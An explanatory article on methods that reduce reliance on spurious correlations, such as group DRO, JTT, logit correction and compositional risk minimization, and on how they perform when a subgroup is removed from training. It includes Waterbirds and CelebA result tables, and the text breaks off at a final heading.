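# Evaluating spurious-correlation mitigation methods on subgroups unseen in training

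## Spurious correlations, groups and the ways a group can be missing

A spurious correlation is a link between a label and some other property of the input that holds in the training data but may not hold elsewhere. Neural networks readily learn such links. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) cite networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on hospital-specific metal tokens in the chest X-rays. Such a network can score well on scans from the hospitals in its training data but poorly on scans from a different hospital.

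Researchers have proposed many methods to keep models from relying on spurious correlations, and they test them on data where those correlations break. In most of these tests, the training set includes a few examples that break the correlation, and most of the methods depend on learning from them. A harder test leaves some kinds of examples out of training entirely.

### The Waterbirds dataset

One dataset is enough to explain the vocabulary. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built Waterbirds by cutting birds out of one collection of photographs and pasting them onto scenes from another. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, pelicans, mallards and so on) from landbirds. The water scenes show ocean or natural lakes, the land scenes bamboo or broadleaf forest. In the training set 95% of each kind of bird appears on the matching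 background, which gives the following counts, as Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*, list them:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

(Kirichenko and colleagues print the same four numbers in the reverse order of their group names, which would make waterbirds on water the largest group. It is the second largest, after landbirds on land.)

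In Waterbirds, the label is the kind of bird. The background is the spurious attribute, a property that predicts the label in training but may not at test time. The bird itself is the core feature, which defines the label and still predicts it when the backgrounds change. A group is the set of examples that share one label and one value of the spurious attribute, so the two kinds of bird and two backgrounds in Waterbirds make four groups.

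A rule that ignores the bird and answers "waterbird" when the background is water and "landbird" otherwise is right on 4,555 of the 4,795 training pictures, or 95%. Always answering "landbird" would be right on 77%. The rule's 240 errors are exactly the pictures in the two mismatched groups. If the background is easier to learn than the birds, a network will tend to learn it first, and will then have little left to gain on average from learning about the birds.

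Average accuracy hides reliance on a spurious correlation, and on Waterbirds this is partly because of how the average is computed. The test set shows each kind of bird equally often on land and on water, because there would otherwise be too few pictures of the rare groups to measure accuracy on those groups. A rule that predicts the kind of bird from the background would score 50% on the raw test pictures. But Sagawa and colleagues weight each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set, where the correlation holds, and this raises the rule's average accuracy to 95%.

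Worst-group accuracy is the accuracy on whichever test group the model classifies worst:

$$\text{WGA}(f)=\min_{g}\;P\big(f(x)=y \mid g\big)$$

The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. Real networks fall in between. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ordinary network until it fitted the training set almost perfectly, and it had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%.

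### Minimising the average loss or the worst group's loss

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimization (ERM). It looks for the network parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the n training examples, where ℓ_i(θ), the loss on example i, grows as the network's output moves away from that example's correct label:

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\frac{\ell_1(\theta)+\ell_2(\theta)+\dots+\ell_n(\theta)}{n}$$

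Collecting the terms by group shows where the trouble comes from. If group g has n_g examples and L_g is its average loss, then

$$J_{\text{ERM}}(\theta)=\sum_{g}\frac{n_g}{n}\,L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\sum_{i\in g}\frac{\ell_i(\theta)}{n_g}$$

Landbirds on land carry 73% of the weight in this sum and waterbirds on land 1.2%. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) throws the weights away and minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

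$$J_{\text{DRO}}(\theta)=\max_{g}\;L_g(\theta)$$

This is the same as minimising the loss under the least favourable mixture of the training groups. The groups can appear in any proportions at test time, even in a test set containing only waterbirds on land.

The list of groups must stay the same between training and test. Group DRO minimises the maximum loss over the groups in the training data, while worst-group accuracy is the minimum accuracy over the groups in the test data. Most of the literature assumes the two lists are identical. For example, *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) describes methods of this kind as ones where training and testing share the same set of groups. If a test group is missing from training, group DRO no longer optimises the quantity that the test measures.

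### What the methods do and which labels they need

The simplest remedy is reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by the inverse of its group's frequency. Resampling, which draws from every group equally often, has much the same effect. With either method, a waterbird on land counts about 62 times as much as a landbird on land. Both methods require a group label for every training example.

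Group DRO needs the same labels. During training it keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss and scales its updates by those weights. It also needs strong regularization to stop the network from fitting the training set perfectly, since a network with zero loss on every example leaves no high-loss group to prioritize. With the penalty on large parameters set to 10,000 times its usual strength, Sagawa and colleagues' group DRO model reached 84.6% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, against 21.3% for ERM under the same penalty.

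Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) needs no group labels on the training set. It trains an ordinary model briefly, collects the training examples that model gets wrong, and trains a second model on data that repeats those examples many times. This relies on the first model's mistakes being mostly exceptions to the spurious correlation. Averaged over four image and text tasks, JTT closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ERM and group DRO. It still uses group labels on a small held-out validation set, where developers choose settings such as the number of repeats. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Change is Hard* that methods which ignore attributes in training usually need them in validation.

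Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, is based on the observation that an ordinary network often learns the core feature but fails to use it. Their ERM network scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary Waterbirds pictures, but 93.7% once they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. DFR therefore keeps the trained network and refits only its last layer, using a small held-out set with equal numbers from each group. Only this set needs group labels. However, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) argue in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* that networks sometimes discard key attributes before the last layer, and they got better results by using features from all layers.

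Logit adjustment changes the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into label probabilities. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Long-tail learning via logit adjustment* for labels with few examples. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) extended it to groups in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction* by adding the logarithm of each group's frequency to the logits during training. For a waterbird on land, the "waterbird" logit must then exceed the "landbird" logit by an extra ln(3,498/56), about 4.1, before the loss becomes small. Their version needs no attribute labels in training because it estimates the background using a second network deliberately biased towards easy examples.

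Invariant risk minimization (IRM) uses a different kind of label, which marks the environment each example comes from. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) assume that the data comes from separate environments, for instance photographs from two countries, with 80% of waterbirds on water in one and 90% in the other. IRM tries to learn a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. The background fails this condition because its link with the label varies, while the shape of the bird should meet it. However, *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* shows that the practical linear form of IRM can miss the invariance even on very simple problems and then generalise worse than ERM. Environment labels are also often unavailable, which motivates *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation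 based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025).

If the training set contains no waterbirds on land, reweighting has no examples of that group to upweight, and group DRO takes its maximum over the other groups only. JTT's first model cannot misclassify pictures it is never given, so the second model gets no extra copies of them. With logit adjustment, an estimated frequency of exactly zero for waterbirds on land gives every landbird on land a loss of zero whatever the network outputs, so those 3,498 pictures stop contributing to training. DFR can still work only if its balanced set contains waterbirds on land, in which case the group is not really unseen. IRM does not need examples of the group, but it does need the correlation between bird and background to vary across environments. If every waterbird is on water and every landbird on land in all environments, the background's relation to the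 label is as invariant as the bird's.

### Degrees of absence

"Missing from training" covers several situations, and they differ in how much the remaining data can still reveal.

| Degree | Birds in training | Birds at test |
|---|---|---|
| Rare group | 56 waterbirds on land among 4,795 pictures | The same four groups in other proportions |
| One missing combination | No waterbirds on land, but the other three groups are present | Waterbirds on land as well |
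| Complete correlation | Waterbirds only on water, landbirds only on land | Both mismatched groups as well |
| Unseen attribute value | Birds on water and in forest | Birds of both kinds in a desert |
| Unseen kind of spurious cue | Backgrounds vary, and no picture contains a boat | Boats behind some birds of both kinds |

The standard Waterbirds test covers only the first row. All four groups are in the training set and only their shares change. Ye and colleagues count 466 landbirds on water and 133 waterbirds on land in the validation set, so developers tune their methods on 599 exceptions to the correlation, compared with 240 in the training set. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the validation set to compare methods under stable settings, and warned that tuning on a skewed one would probably be harder and noisier. A high score on the standard test is good evidence that a method can exploit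 rare exceptions, but it doesn't show how the method behaves when there are none.

When only waterbirds on land are missing, the training data still contains evidence against the background rule, which gets all 184 landbirds on water wrong. But the data no longer rules out answering "waterbird" only when the bird looks like one and there is water behind it, because that rule fits every remaining training picture. It fails on every waterbird on land.

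Under complete correlation, the 184 pictures are removed too, and the background rule and the bird rule both score 100% on the remaining 4,555. This is underspecification, where several different rules fit the training data equally well. Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) list it among the origins of spurious correlations in their survey *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. When introducing their logit correction, Liu and colleagues state that a spurious attribute cannot be disentangled from other features if the correlation holds in all samples. That is right about what the labels alone can determine. A network may still learn the bird rule, but only because of something other than the training labels, such as its architecture or earlier training on other pictures.

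An attribute value that never appears in training is a different kind of gap. A network whose training images of forests show only landbirds may have learned something false about forests, but it has learned nothing about deserts, so its prediction for a desert image depends on whether it represents sand as more like forest or water. Yang and colleagues call this case attribute generalization and define it by attribute values with zero probability in training and positive probability at test. Their check is looser than this definition because it flags any dataset with a test group absent from training, including groups that are missing combinations of familiar values. A result reported as attribute generalization can therefore belong to either row of the table.

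The case in the last row is the hardest to prepare for, because nobody can list the groups in advance. An annotator who labels the background of every picture does not label boats, and has none to label if no training picture contains one. Balancing the backgrounds perfectly would not help either, because a network that had seen boats in earlier training, nearly always on water, might still treat a boat as a sign of a waterbird.

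## Testing on one combination removed from training

An experimenter can create a missing combination by deleting one group from a standard dataset. In *Compositional Risk Minimization*, Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2025) did this to five datasets and adapted a sixth that already lacked some combinations.

### The leave-one-group-out protocol

The procedure for a dataset is:

1. Choose a group, such as waterbirds on land.
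2. Delete all of its examples from the training set and the validation set.
3. Leave the test set whole, so that it still contains every group.
4. Train each method on what remains, and choose its settings by its accuracy on the remaining validation groups, counting each group equally.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set, put the group back and repeat with the next group.
6. Average the scores over all the removals.

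The second step covers the validation set because developers who tune a method on waterbirds on land are already using information about that group.

Besides Waterbirds, the datasets are CelebA (celebrity portraits, labelled blond or not, with gender as the spurious attribute), MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors), MultiNLI (pairs of sentences, labelled by whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, with negation words as the spurious attribute), CivilComments (toxic and non-toxic comments that mention one of eight demographic identities) and NICO++ (60 image classes and six attribute values). Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift each have four groups to remove, MultiNLI has six and CivilComments has 16. The NICO++ training set, however, already lacked 23 of the 360 combinations because earlier researchers had dropped those with fewer than 75 examples,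 so Mahajan and colleagues only deleted the same 23 from the validation set.

The paper compares seven existing methods: ERM, group DRO, logit correction, IRM, supervised logit adjustment, risk extrapolation (VREx) and Mixup. Supervised logit adjustment is closely related to logit correction but uses known group labels. VREx penalises differences in loss between parts of the training data, and Mixup trains on blends of pairs of examples. The paper also proposes compositional risk minimization, a method designed for combinations missing from training. Every method started from a pretrained network, with five randomly drawn settings tried for each and three training runs.

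### Scores with and without the removal

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, first with no group removed and then averaged over the removals.

| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction | Supervised logit adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.3 → 43.0 | 87.3 → 42.3 | 88.7 → 75.5 | 89.7 → 77.3 |
| CelebA | 52.0 → 39.0 | 91.0 → 67.8 | 90.0 → 57.4 | 86.7 → 57.4 |
| MetaShift | 63.0 → 60.5 | 80.7 → 63.8 | 80.0 → 68.2 | 80.0 → 63.0 |
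| MultiNLI | 68.0 → 7.5 | 57.0 → 34.3 | 74.3 → 54.3 | 71.7 → 55.0 |
| CivilComments | 61.0 → 55.9 | 64.7 → 61.6 | 67.3 → 65.7 | 66.3 → 65.6 |
| NICO++ | 35.3 → 35.3 | 33.7 → 36.7 | 35.3 → 35.3 | 35.3 → 33.0 |

When one combination is removed from training on Waterbirds, group DRO loses its entire 25-point lead over ERM, and IRM falls from 72.3 to 28.7, well below ERM. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) leaves Waterbirds out of its experiments partly because scores on it have saturated. Group DRO and the two logit methods do score within three points of each other on the standard test, but they are 35 points apart after the removal.

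The methods rank differently on CelebA. Group DRO drops 23 points but stays 29 points ahead of ERM, and it beats both logit methods, which beat it easily on Waterbirds. Results on CivilComments hardly change on average, perhaps because each removal leaves 15 of the 16 groups. The NICO++ row doesn't measure the effect of removal, because the results on either side of the arrow use the same training set and differ only in validation data.

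Group DRO's scores before the removal are in line with other work on Waterbirds but not on MultiNLI. On Waterbirds it scored 87.3, while *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) lists 91.4 and *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports 82.2. These differences are too small to explain a fall to 42.3. On MultiNLI, the 2025 paper lists 77.7 for group DRO, whereas Mahajan and colleagues got 57.0, which is below their own ERM. One possible reason is that they searched only weak penalties on large parameters, up to 0.001, and group DRO often needs a strong one. The drop from 57.0 to 34.3 is therefore a poor measure of how much the removal harms group DRO on MultiNLI.

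### Why balancing the remaining groups is not enough

Suppose the four Waterbirds groups matter equally at test. With L_g for the average loss on group g, and waterbirds on land as group 4, the loss to minimise is

$$R(\theta)=\tfrac14\big(L_1+L_2+L_3+L_4\big)$$

With no examples of group 4 to upweight, reweighting minimises

$$J(\theta)=\tfrac14\big(L_1+L_2+L_3\big)=R(\theta)-\tfrac14 L_4$$

Fang, Lu and colleagues (2023) proved the general version in *Generalizing Importance Weighting to A Universal Solver for Distribution Shift Problems*. Whenever some of the test distribution lies outside the training distribution, the reweighted objective is smaller than the true test loss for every classifier, and the difference is the loss on the part that training doesn't cover. A classifier can therefore minimize the reweighted objective J while L_4, its loss on the removed combination, is arbitrarily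 large. Their remedy adds validation examples from the missing region to the training set, but the leave-one-group-out protocol doesn't allow this.

Group DRO has the same gap. Adding the empty group to its list of groups would change nothing, because that group has no examples from which to compute a loss.

This would matter less if balancing the three seen groups at least removed the link between background and bird, but it doesn't. Give each seen group a third of the total weight:

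| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Waterbird | 0 | 1/3 |

On water, the two kinds of bird are equally common, so the background is no guide. On land,

$$P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{land})=\frac{1/3}{1/3+0}=1$$

With all four groups at a quarter each, the probability of a landbird given a land background is one half. In the three-group data, balancing lowers the correlation between background and label from about 0.90 to 0.50. Other weights don't help, because the probability of a landbird given a land background is 1 for any positive weight on landbirds on land. Setting that weight to zero removes the correlation, but it also discards every land picture, so the network has to classify land pictures at test time without having trained on any.

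Balancing therefore does not remove the shortcut of looking at the bird only when there is water behind it. If some birds are hard to make out, this shortcut does better in training than looking only at the bird, because it is always right on the training images with land backgrounds.

Mahajan and colleagues give a toy example in which one can calculate how much accuracy is lost on a group missing from training. Each group is a round cloud of points with standard deviation 1, centred on a corner of the square (±1, ±1), and the task is to tell whether the centre's first coordinate is positive. With all four clouds in training, the best rule uses only a point's first coordinate and is right on 84% of each cloud. If the cloud at (−1, −1) is missing and the other three have equal weight, the best rule for the training data uses both coordinates, and its accuracy on the missing cloud is about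 46%. More data from the same three groups or longer training would not help, because this rule is already optimal for those groups at equal weight.

Balancing can even create a shortcut. When Mahajan and colleagues removed non-blond men from CelebA, the only men left in training were blond (1,387, according to *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*). They are a small part of the training set, so associating men with blond hair does little to reduce ERM's loss, and its worst-group accuracy was 86.7%. Group DRO can give those men far more weight, which makes the association more useful, and it scored 72.7%. Something similar probably happened when they removed landbirds on water. Waterbirds are 24% of the remaining pictures but get two-thirds of the weight if the three groups count equally, which favours predicting "waterbird" whenever there is water. Group DRO scored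 11.7% there and ERM 28.0%.

*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) covers a milder case, in which the neglected group is in the training data but unlabelled. Methods that use group labels can do worse than standard training in this case too.

### What the average over removals hides

The individual removals differ so much that their average often describes none of them. These are the worst-group accuracies for the two datasets where group DRO fell furthest:

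| Group removed | ERM | Group DRO | Logit correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 67.0 | 59.7 | 82.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 28.0 | 11.7 | 72.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3 | 67.0 | 79.0 |
| Waterbirds on water | 38.7 | 31.0 | 69.0 |
| Non-blond women | 37.7 | 75.0 | 82.3 |
| Non-blond men | 86.7 | 72.7 | 71.0 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 71.7 | 21.0 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 51.7 | 55.3 |

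(The paper's text attributes logit correction's 69.0 to the removal of landbirds on water, but its detailed results list it under waterbirds on water.)

Group DRO scores lowest on Waterbirds when the combination removed from training has 184 pictures, under 4% of the training set. In the worked example above, with waterbirds on land missing, it still scores 67.0, nearly 29 points above ERM. Group DRO could use the shortcut here, but it evidently does not rely on it completely.

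Removing a group from training can also raise worst-group accuracy. On CelebA, ERM's rises from 52.0 with every group in training to 86.7 without non-blond men. Most men in the full dataset are not blond, so a model trained with ERM learns to treat being a man as evidence against blond hair. Deleting the non-blond men removes that correlation. ERM's average drop of 13 points on CelebA therefore combines this 35-point gain with three losses, the largest of 48 points.

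MultiNLI is the extreme case, with group DRO's score depending heavily on which combination was removed. When Mahajan and colleagues removed one label's sentence pairs without negation words, repeating this for each of the three labels, group DRO scored 1.7%, 0.0% and 0.0%. When they instead removed one label's pairs with negation words, it scored 74.0%, 72.7% and 57.3%. The six scores average 34.3%, which is at least 23 points from any of them. In their worst single removals, ERM also scored 0.0% and logit correction scored 20.0%.

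It is not obvious why logit correction holds up so well on Waterbirds. If waterbirds on land have an estimated frequency of exactly zero, the method ignores landbirds on land. Only the water pictures remain, and in those the background does not help distinguish the two bird types. That could explain the score of 79.0. But by the same reasoning, removing either blond women or non-blond women from CelebA should reduce training to the pictures of men, yet the scores are 21.0 and 82.3, respectively. Either the implementation avoids exact zeros or choosing settings on different validation groups makes a very large difference.

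A further problem is that the worst group need not be the unseen one. Mahajan and colleagues report average, group-balanced and worst-group accuracy for each removal, but never the accuracy on the removed group itself. For Waterbirds it is possible to work some of it out. Landbirds make up about 78% of the test pictures, as they do of the validation pictures, and each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds. With waterbirds on water removed, ERM has an average accuracy of 86.3% and a group-balanced accuracy of 69.3%. If A is its accuracy on landbirds and B its accuracy on waterbirds, then

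$$0.78A+0.22B=86.3,\qquad \tfrac12(A+B)=69.3$$

which gives A ≈ 100 and B ≈ 39. The worst group scores 38.7, so ERM must have done about equally badly on waterbirds on water, which it never saw, and waterbirds on land, which it did. The likely cause is that only 56 of the 3,738 remaining training pictures show waterbirds at all, and the network calls most of them landbirds whatever the background. The same calculation for the removal of landbirds on land puts both landbird groups at about 67%.

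Removing either of the small groups reveals the reliance on the background that the test is meant to measure. When landbirds on water are removed, ERM correctly classifies 28% of one landbird group and nearly 100% of the other. When waterbirds on land are removed, its accuracy on the two waterbird groups is about 38% and 96%. In both cases the low-scoring group is almost certainly the unseen one. The average over all four removals therefore combines two results that reflect reliance on the background with two that, at least for ERM, mostly reflect a shortage of one kind of bird in training.

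Worst-group accuracy is still a lower limit on the unseen group's accuracy, so a high score means that accuracy on the unseen group is also high. A low score could come from either the unseen group or a seen one. To identify which, researchers would have to report the accuracy on the unseen group and on the worst seen group for each combination they remove.

Small test groups also make worst-group accuracy noisy. CelebA's test set contains only 180 blond men, according to *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization*. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives that group's score a standard error of almost 4 points. The errors that Mahajan and colleagues report do not include this, because all three of their runs use the same test pictures. The noise is much worse when Mahajan and colleagues split CelebA into 32 groups by adding eyeglasses, hats and earrings as attributes.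 With no group removed from training, supervised logit adjustment had a worst-group accuracy of 26.3% with a standard error of 26.3, which is what three runs scoring 0, 0 and 79 would give.

### Later work with removed groups

Gaudi, Sreekumar and Boddeti (2025), in *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data*, used one case from the protocol, CelebA without blond women. They trained an image generator on the other three groups, with an extra penalty that pushes it to treat hair colour and gender as independent, and used it to produce 20,000 pictures covering all four groups. A classifier trained only on these pictures reached a worst-group accuracy of 80.7%, so its accuracy on blond women was at least that high. Training on pictures from an ordinary generator gave a worst-group accuracy of 55.8%. This is a good result on one of the hardest removals, but the comparison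 with other methods is only approximate. Gaudi and colleagues tested their classifier on pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels and copied the baseline scores from Mahajan and colleagues, who used a larger network. Average accuracy was also lower, at 84.1% against 91.7% for group DRO. They did not try the other three removals, and the earlier results show that performance on one removal is a poor guide to performance on the rest.

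*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* removes both small groups from Waterbirds, so bird type and background are perfectly correlated in training, and group DRO falls from 82.2% to 27.6%. Surprisingly, this is higher than the 11.7% Mahajan and colleagues found after removing only landbirds on water. The comparison is rough because the training settings differ, but it fits the idea that label balance matters. Weighting the two remaining groups equally gives each kind of bird half the weight, whereas removing only landbirds on water leaves three groups and gives waterbirds two-thirds of the weight.

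In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested only on combinations that were absent from training, which avoids the question of which group failed. They trained more than 5,000 models on six image datasets with several labelled properties each, such as shape, size and colour, and counted a prediction as correct only if every property was right. They also varied how many properties an unseen combination could share with its nearest training example. Accuracy usually fell as the number of shared properties fell, even when the amount and variety of training data were held fixed. A dataset with one label and one spurious attribute doesn't allow this variation. If waterbirds on land are removed from Waterbirds, they share either the bird or the background with each of their nearest training groups, so the test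 covers only one level of difficulty. Scoring only the unseen combinations also doesn't show whether a method improved on them by getting worse on the groups it had seen.

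## When an unseen combination can be predicted from seen ones

When waterbirds on land are missing from training, many rules fit the other three groups perfectly but give different predictions for the missing one. Choosing between them requires an assumption about how the missing group relates to the rest. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the kind of bird and the background affect a picture separately. If so, the three seen groups determine what waterbirds on land look like, and a classifier can be adapted to that group without training on any examples of it.

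### One energy term for each attribute

An energy is a number that is low when a picture fits a description well and high when it fits badly. In an additive energy distribution, each attribute has its own energy, and the energies add up:

$$p(x\mid y,a)=\frac{\exp\big(-E_1(x,y)-E_2(x,a)\big)}{Z(y,a)}$$

Here p(x | y, a) is the probability of picture x among all pictures of bird y on background a. E₁ measures how badly the picture fits that kind of bird, and E₂ measures how badly it fits that background. For each group, the constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one.

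The exponential of a sum is a product, so a picture has high probability as a waterbird on land only if it fits both "waterbird" and "land". Each energy can be any function of the whole picture, however complicated. The formula excludes only a third energy that depends on bird and background jointly.

Modeling ordinary photographs of ducks would probably require that third energy, because a waterbird's appearance depends on what is underneath it. A mallard's legs, for example, are visible on grass but not on a pond. The Waterbirds dataset avoids this problem because its images are cut-out birds pasted onto separate scenes. If the bird's outline is visible, the pixels inside it depend only on the kind of bird and the pixels outside it only on the background, so the additive form should be close to exact.

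*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) reviews earlier theory on additive decoders, which makes the stricter assumption that the image itself is a sum of parts, one for each attribute. This suits separate objects in separate places but not, for example, the shape and colour of one object, which can have separate energies but do not add up pixel by pixel.

Additivity gives a formula for the missing group:

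$$p(x\mid \text{waterbird, land})\;\propto\;\frac{p(x\mid \text{landbird, land})\;p(x\mid \text{waterbird, water})}{p(x\mid \text{landbird, water})}$$

The numerator contains all four energies, and dividing by the probability for landbirds on water cancels the two unwanted ones. One can check this on the toy example with four round clouds of points centred on the corners of a square. If the cloud at (−1, −1) is missing, the formula gives another round cloud of the same width, with its centre at

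$$(-1,1)-(1,1)+(1,-1)=(-1,-1)$$

Under additivity, the unseen group is predicted by combining the logarithms of the seen groups' probabilities, not by mixing the groups themselves. Some methods, including risk extrapolation (VREx), assume instead that the test distribution is a weighted combination of the training distributions, but no mixture of the three seen clouds has its centre at (−1, −1) and the right shape.

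### The discrete affine hull

To find out which missing groups have such a formula, write each group as a code of four digits. The first two digits are 1 0 for a waterbird and 0 1 for a landbird, and the last two are 1 0 for water and 0 1 for land. Then

$$\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{waterbird, land}}=\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{landbird, land}}-\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{landbird, water}}+\underbrace{\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}}_{\text{waterbird, water}}$$

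The discrete affine hull of the seen groups is the set of all valid group codes that are weighted sums of seen codes, with weights that add up to one. Weights can be negative, like the −1 here. A group's total energy is the sum of the energies its code picks out, so the weights that produce its code from the seen codes also produce its energy from the seen groups' energies. Mahajan and colleagues prove that if an additive model matches the true distribution of every seen group, it also matches the distribution of every group in the hull.

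Now suppose that training contains only the two majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. A weighted sum of their codes, with weight w on the first, is

$$w\begin{bmatrix}1\\0\\1\\0\end{bmatrix}+(1-w)\begin{bmatrix}0\\1\\0\\1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}w\\1-w\\w\\1-w\end{bmatrix}$$

The first and third digits are always equal, but the code for waterbirds on land needs a 1 and a 0 there. The only valid codes in the hull come from w = 1 and w = 0, which give the two groups already in training.

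The reason is that nothing in the data separates the bird's energy from the background's. Adding any function of the picture to the waterbird energy and subtracting it from the water energy leaves the prediction for waterbirds on water the same, but completely changes the predictions for the two mismatched groups. Mahajan and colleagues use this to prove that no guarantee of this kind is possible outside the hull. Under complete correlation, additivity doesn't help, so a method needs some other source of information.

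With two attributes, a graph shows which combinations are in the hull. It has a dot for each kind of bird and each background, and a line between two dots whenever training includes that combination. A combination is in the hull exactly when a path of lines connects its bird and its background. If training includes every Waterbirds group except waterbirds on land, the path from "waterbird" to "land" goes through "water" and "landbird", and its three lines correspond to the three terms of the equation above, with alternating signs. If training includes only the majority groups, the dots form two separate pairs with no path between them.

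If each attribute has d values, connecting all 2d dots takes at least 2d − 1 lines, so 2d − 1 well-chosen combinations can determine all d². For m attributes the minimum is m(d − 1) + 1. Mahajan and colleagues also ask how many combinations are enough if one draws them at random. Their answer is that

$$s\;\ge\;2cd\,(m+1+\ln d)$$

draws put all dᵐ combinations in the hull with probability at least 1 − 1/c. With 20 attributes of 10 values each, there are 10²⁰ combinations, but about 4,660 random draws are enough with 90% probability, and 181 well-chosen ones would do.

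In real data, however, combinations are not missing at random, because a strong spurious correlation removes the ones needed to predict the rest. If 50 kinds of bird each appeared only on their own background, training would contain 50 combinations, and none of the other 2,450 could be predicted from them.

### How compositional risk minimization works

Compositional risk minimization (CRM) turns this theory into a classifier. It would be very hard to model the probability of every possible picture, mainly because of the constants Z, so CRM learns only to tell the groups apart. On Waterbirds it works as follows:

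1. Train a network to predict bird and background together. The network outputs four energies, one for each kind of bird and one for each background. The logit for a group is minus the sum of its two energies, plus the logarithm of the group's share of the training set, minus a learned bias B for that group.
2. Compute a new bias B* for all four groups, including the missing one, from the training pictures.
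3. At test time, replace the training shares with a uniform prior, which gives each group a probability of one quarter, and replace B with B*. Turn the four logits into probabilities and add up the two backgrounds for each kind of bird.

The second step is necessary because the bias stands in for log Z, which differs between groups. Training adjusts the bias of a seen group but has no examples with which to adjust the bias of the missing one. CRM therefore estimates it by averaging over the n training pictures:

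$$B^*(y,a)=\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\exp\big(-E_1(x_i,y)-E_2(x_i,a)\big)}{\sum_{\text{seen }(y',a')}\exp\big(-E_1(x_i,y')-E_2(x_i,a')+\log p(y',a')-B(y',a')\big)}$$

This is importance sampling. The denominator measures how common pictures like xᵢ are in training, so dividing by it cancels the influence of the training distribution. The average then estimates the missing group's Z up to a factor that all groups share. The estimate comes entirely from pictures of other groups, so if few of them look anything like a waterbird on land, it will depend heavily on those few.

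In the four-cloud example, a classifier trained on three clouds divides the plane into three regions, none for the missing cloud. After the change of bias and prior, CRM divides the plane into four quadrants. The predicted label then depends only on the sign of the first coordinate, and accuracy on the missing cloud rises from about 46% to 84%. Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the best possible predictions on the test distribution if the distributions are additive, the missing group is in the hull, the trained classifier is exact and the test prior is correct.

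### Scores with and without the extrapolated bias

The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. The last three columns average the results of removing each combination in turn, and the final column shows the best of the seven other methods.

| Dataset | CRM, nothing removed | CRM | CRM with learned bias B | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 77.3 |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 81.8 | 58.9 | 67.8 |
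| MetaShift | 74.7 | 73.4 | 58.7 | 68.2 |
| MultiNLI | 74.7 | 58.7 | 30.4 | 55.0 |
| CivilComments | 70.0 | 67.9 | 52.4 | 65.7 |
| NICO++ | 39.0 | 40.3 | 31.0 | 37.3 |

CRM has the highest average on all six datasets, but some of the leads are small. On Waterbirds it is 1.4 points ahead of supervised logit adjustment, with standard errors of at least a point on both scores. The lead on CelebA is much larger, at 14 points, because every other method does badly on at least one removal. When blond men are missing, CRM scores 88.0 and no other method exceeds 55.3. In each of the other three cases, a different method beats CRM or comes within two points of it. CRM's lowest score for any removal on CelebA is 73.3.

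CRM is not always so reliable. On MultiNLI, it scored 31.0 when one label's sentence pairs without negation words were missing, though the other methods did even worse. On MetaShift, ERM scored 80.3 and CRM 73.3 when indoor cats were missing. NICO++ shows that being in the hull isn't enough for a good score. With its 60 classes and six contexts, 65 well-chosen combinations would put all the others in the hull, and training has 337. Only 23 are missing, too few for any to fall outside the hull as long as every class appears in training. Yet CRM's worst-group accuracy is only 40.3%.

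Replacing the extrapolated bias with the learned one lowers performance by 23 points on both Waterbirds and CelebA. This shows that the missing group needs a sensible bias, but it is a weak test of whether B* is the best one, because the learned bias of a missing group gets practically no training and is therefore more or less arbitrary.

The benefit of additivity should grow with the number of attributes. On the 32-group version of CelebA, CRM scored 63.2 and the next best method scored 34.3. CRM needs only ten energies for the 32 groups, two for each of the five attributes. The other methods treat the four spurious attributes as one attribute with 16 values, so they cannot apply what they learn about hats on women to hats on men.

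### What CRM needs

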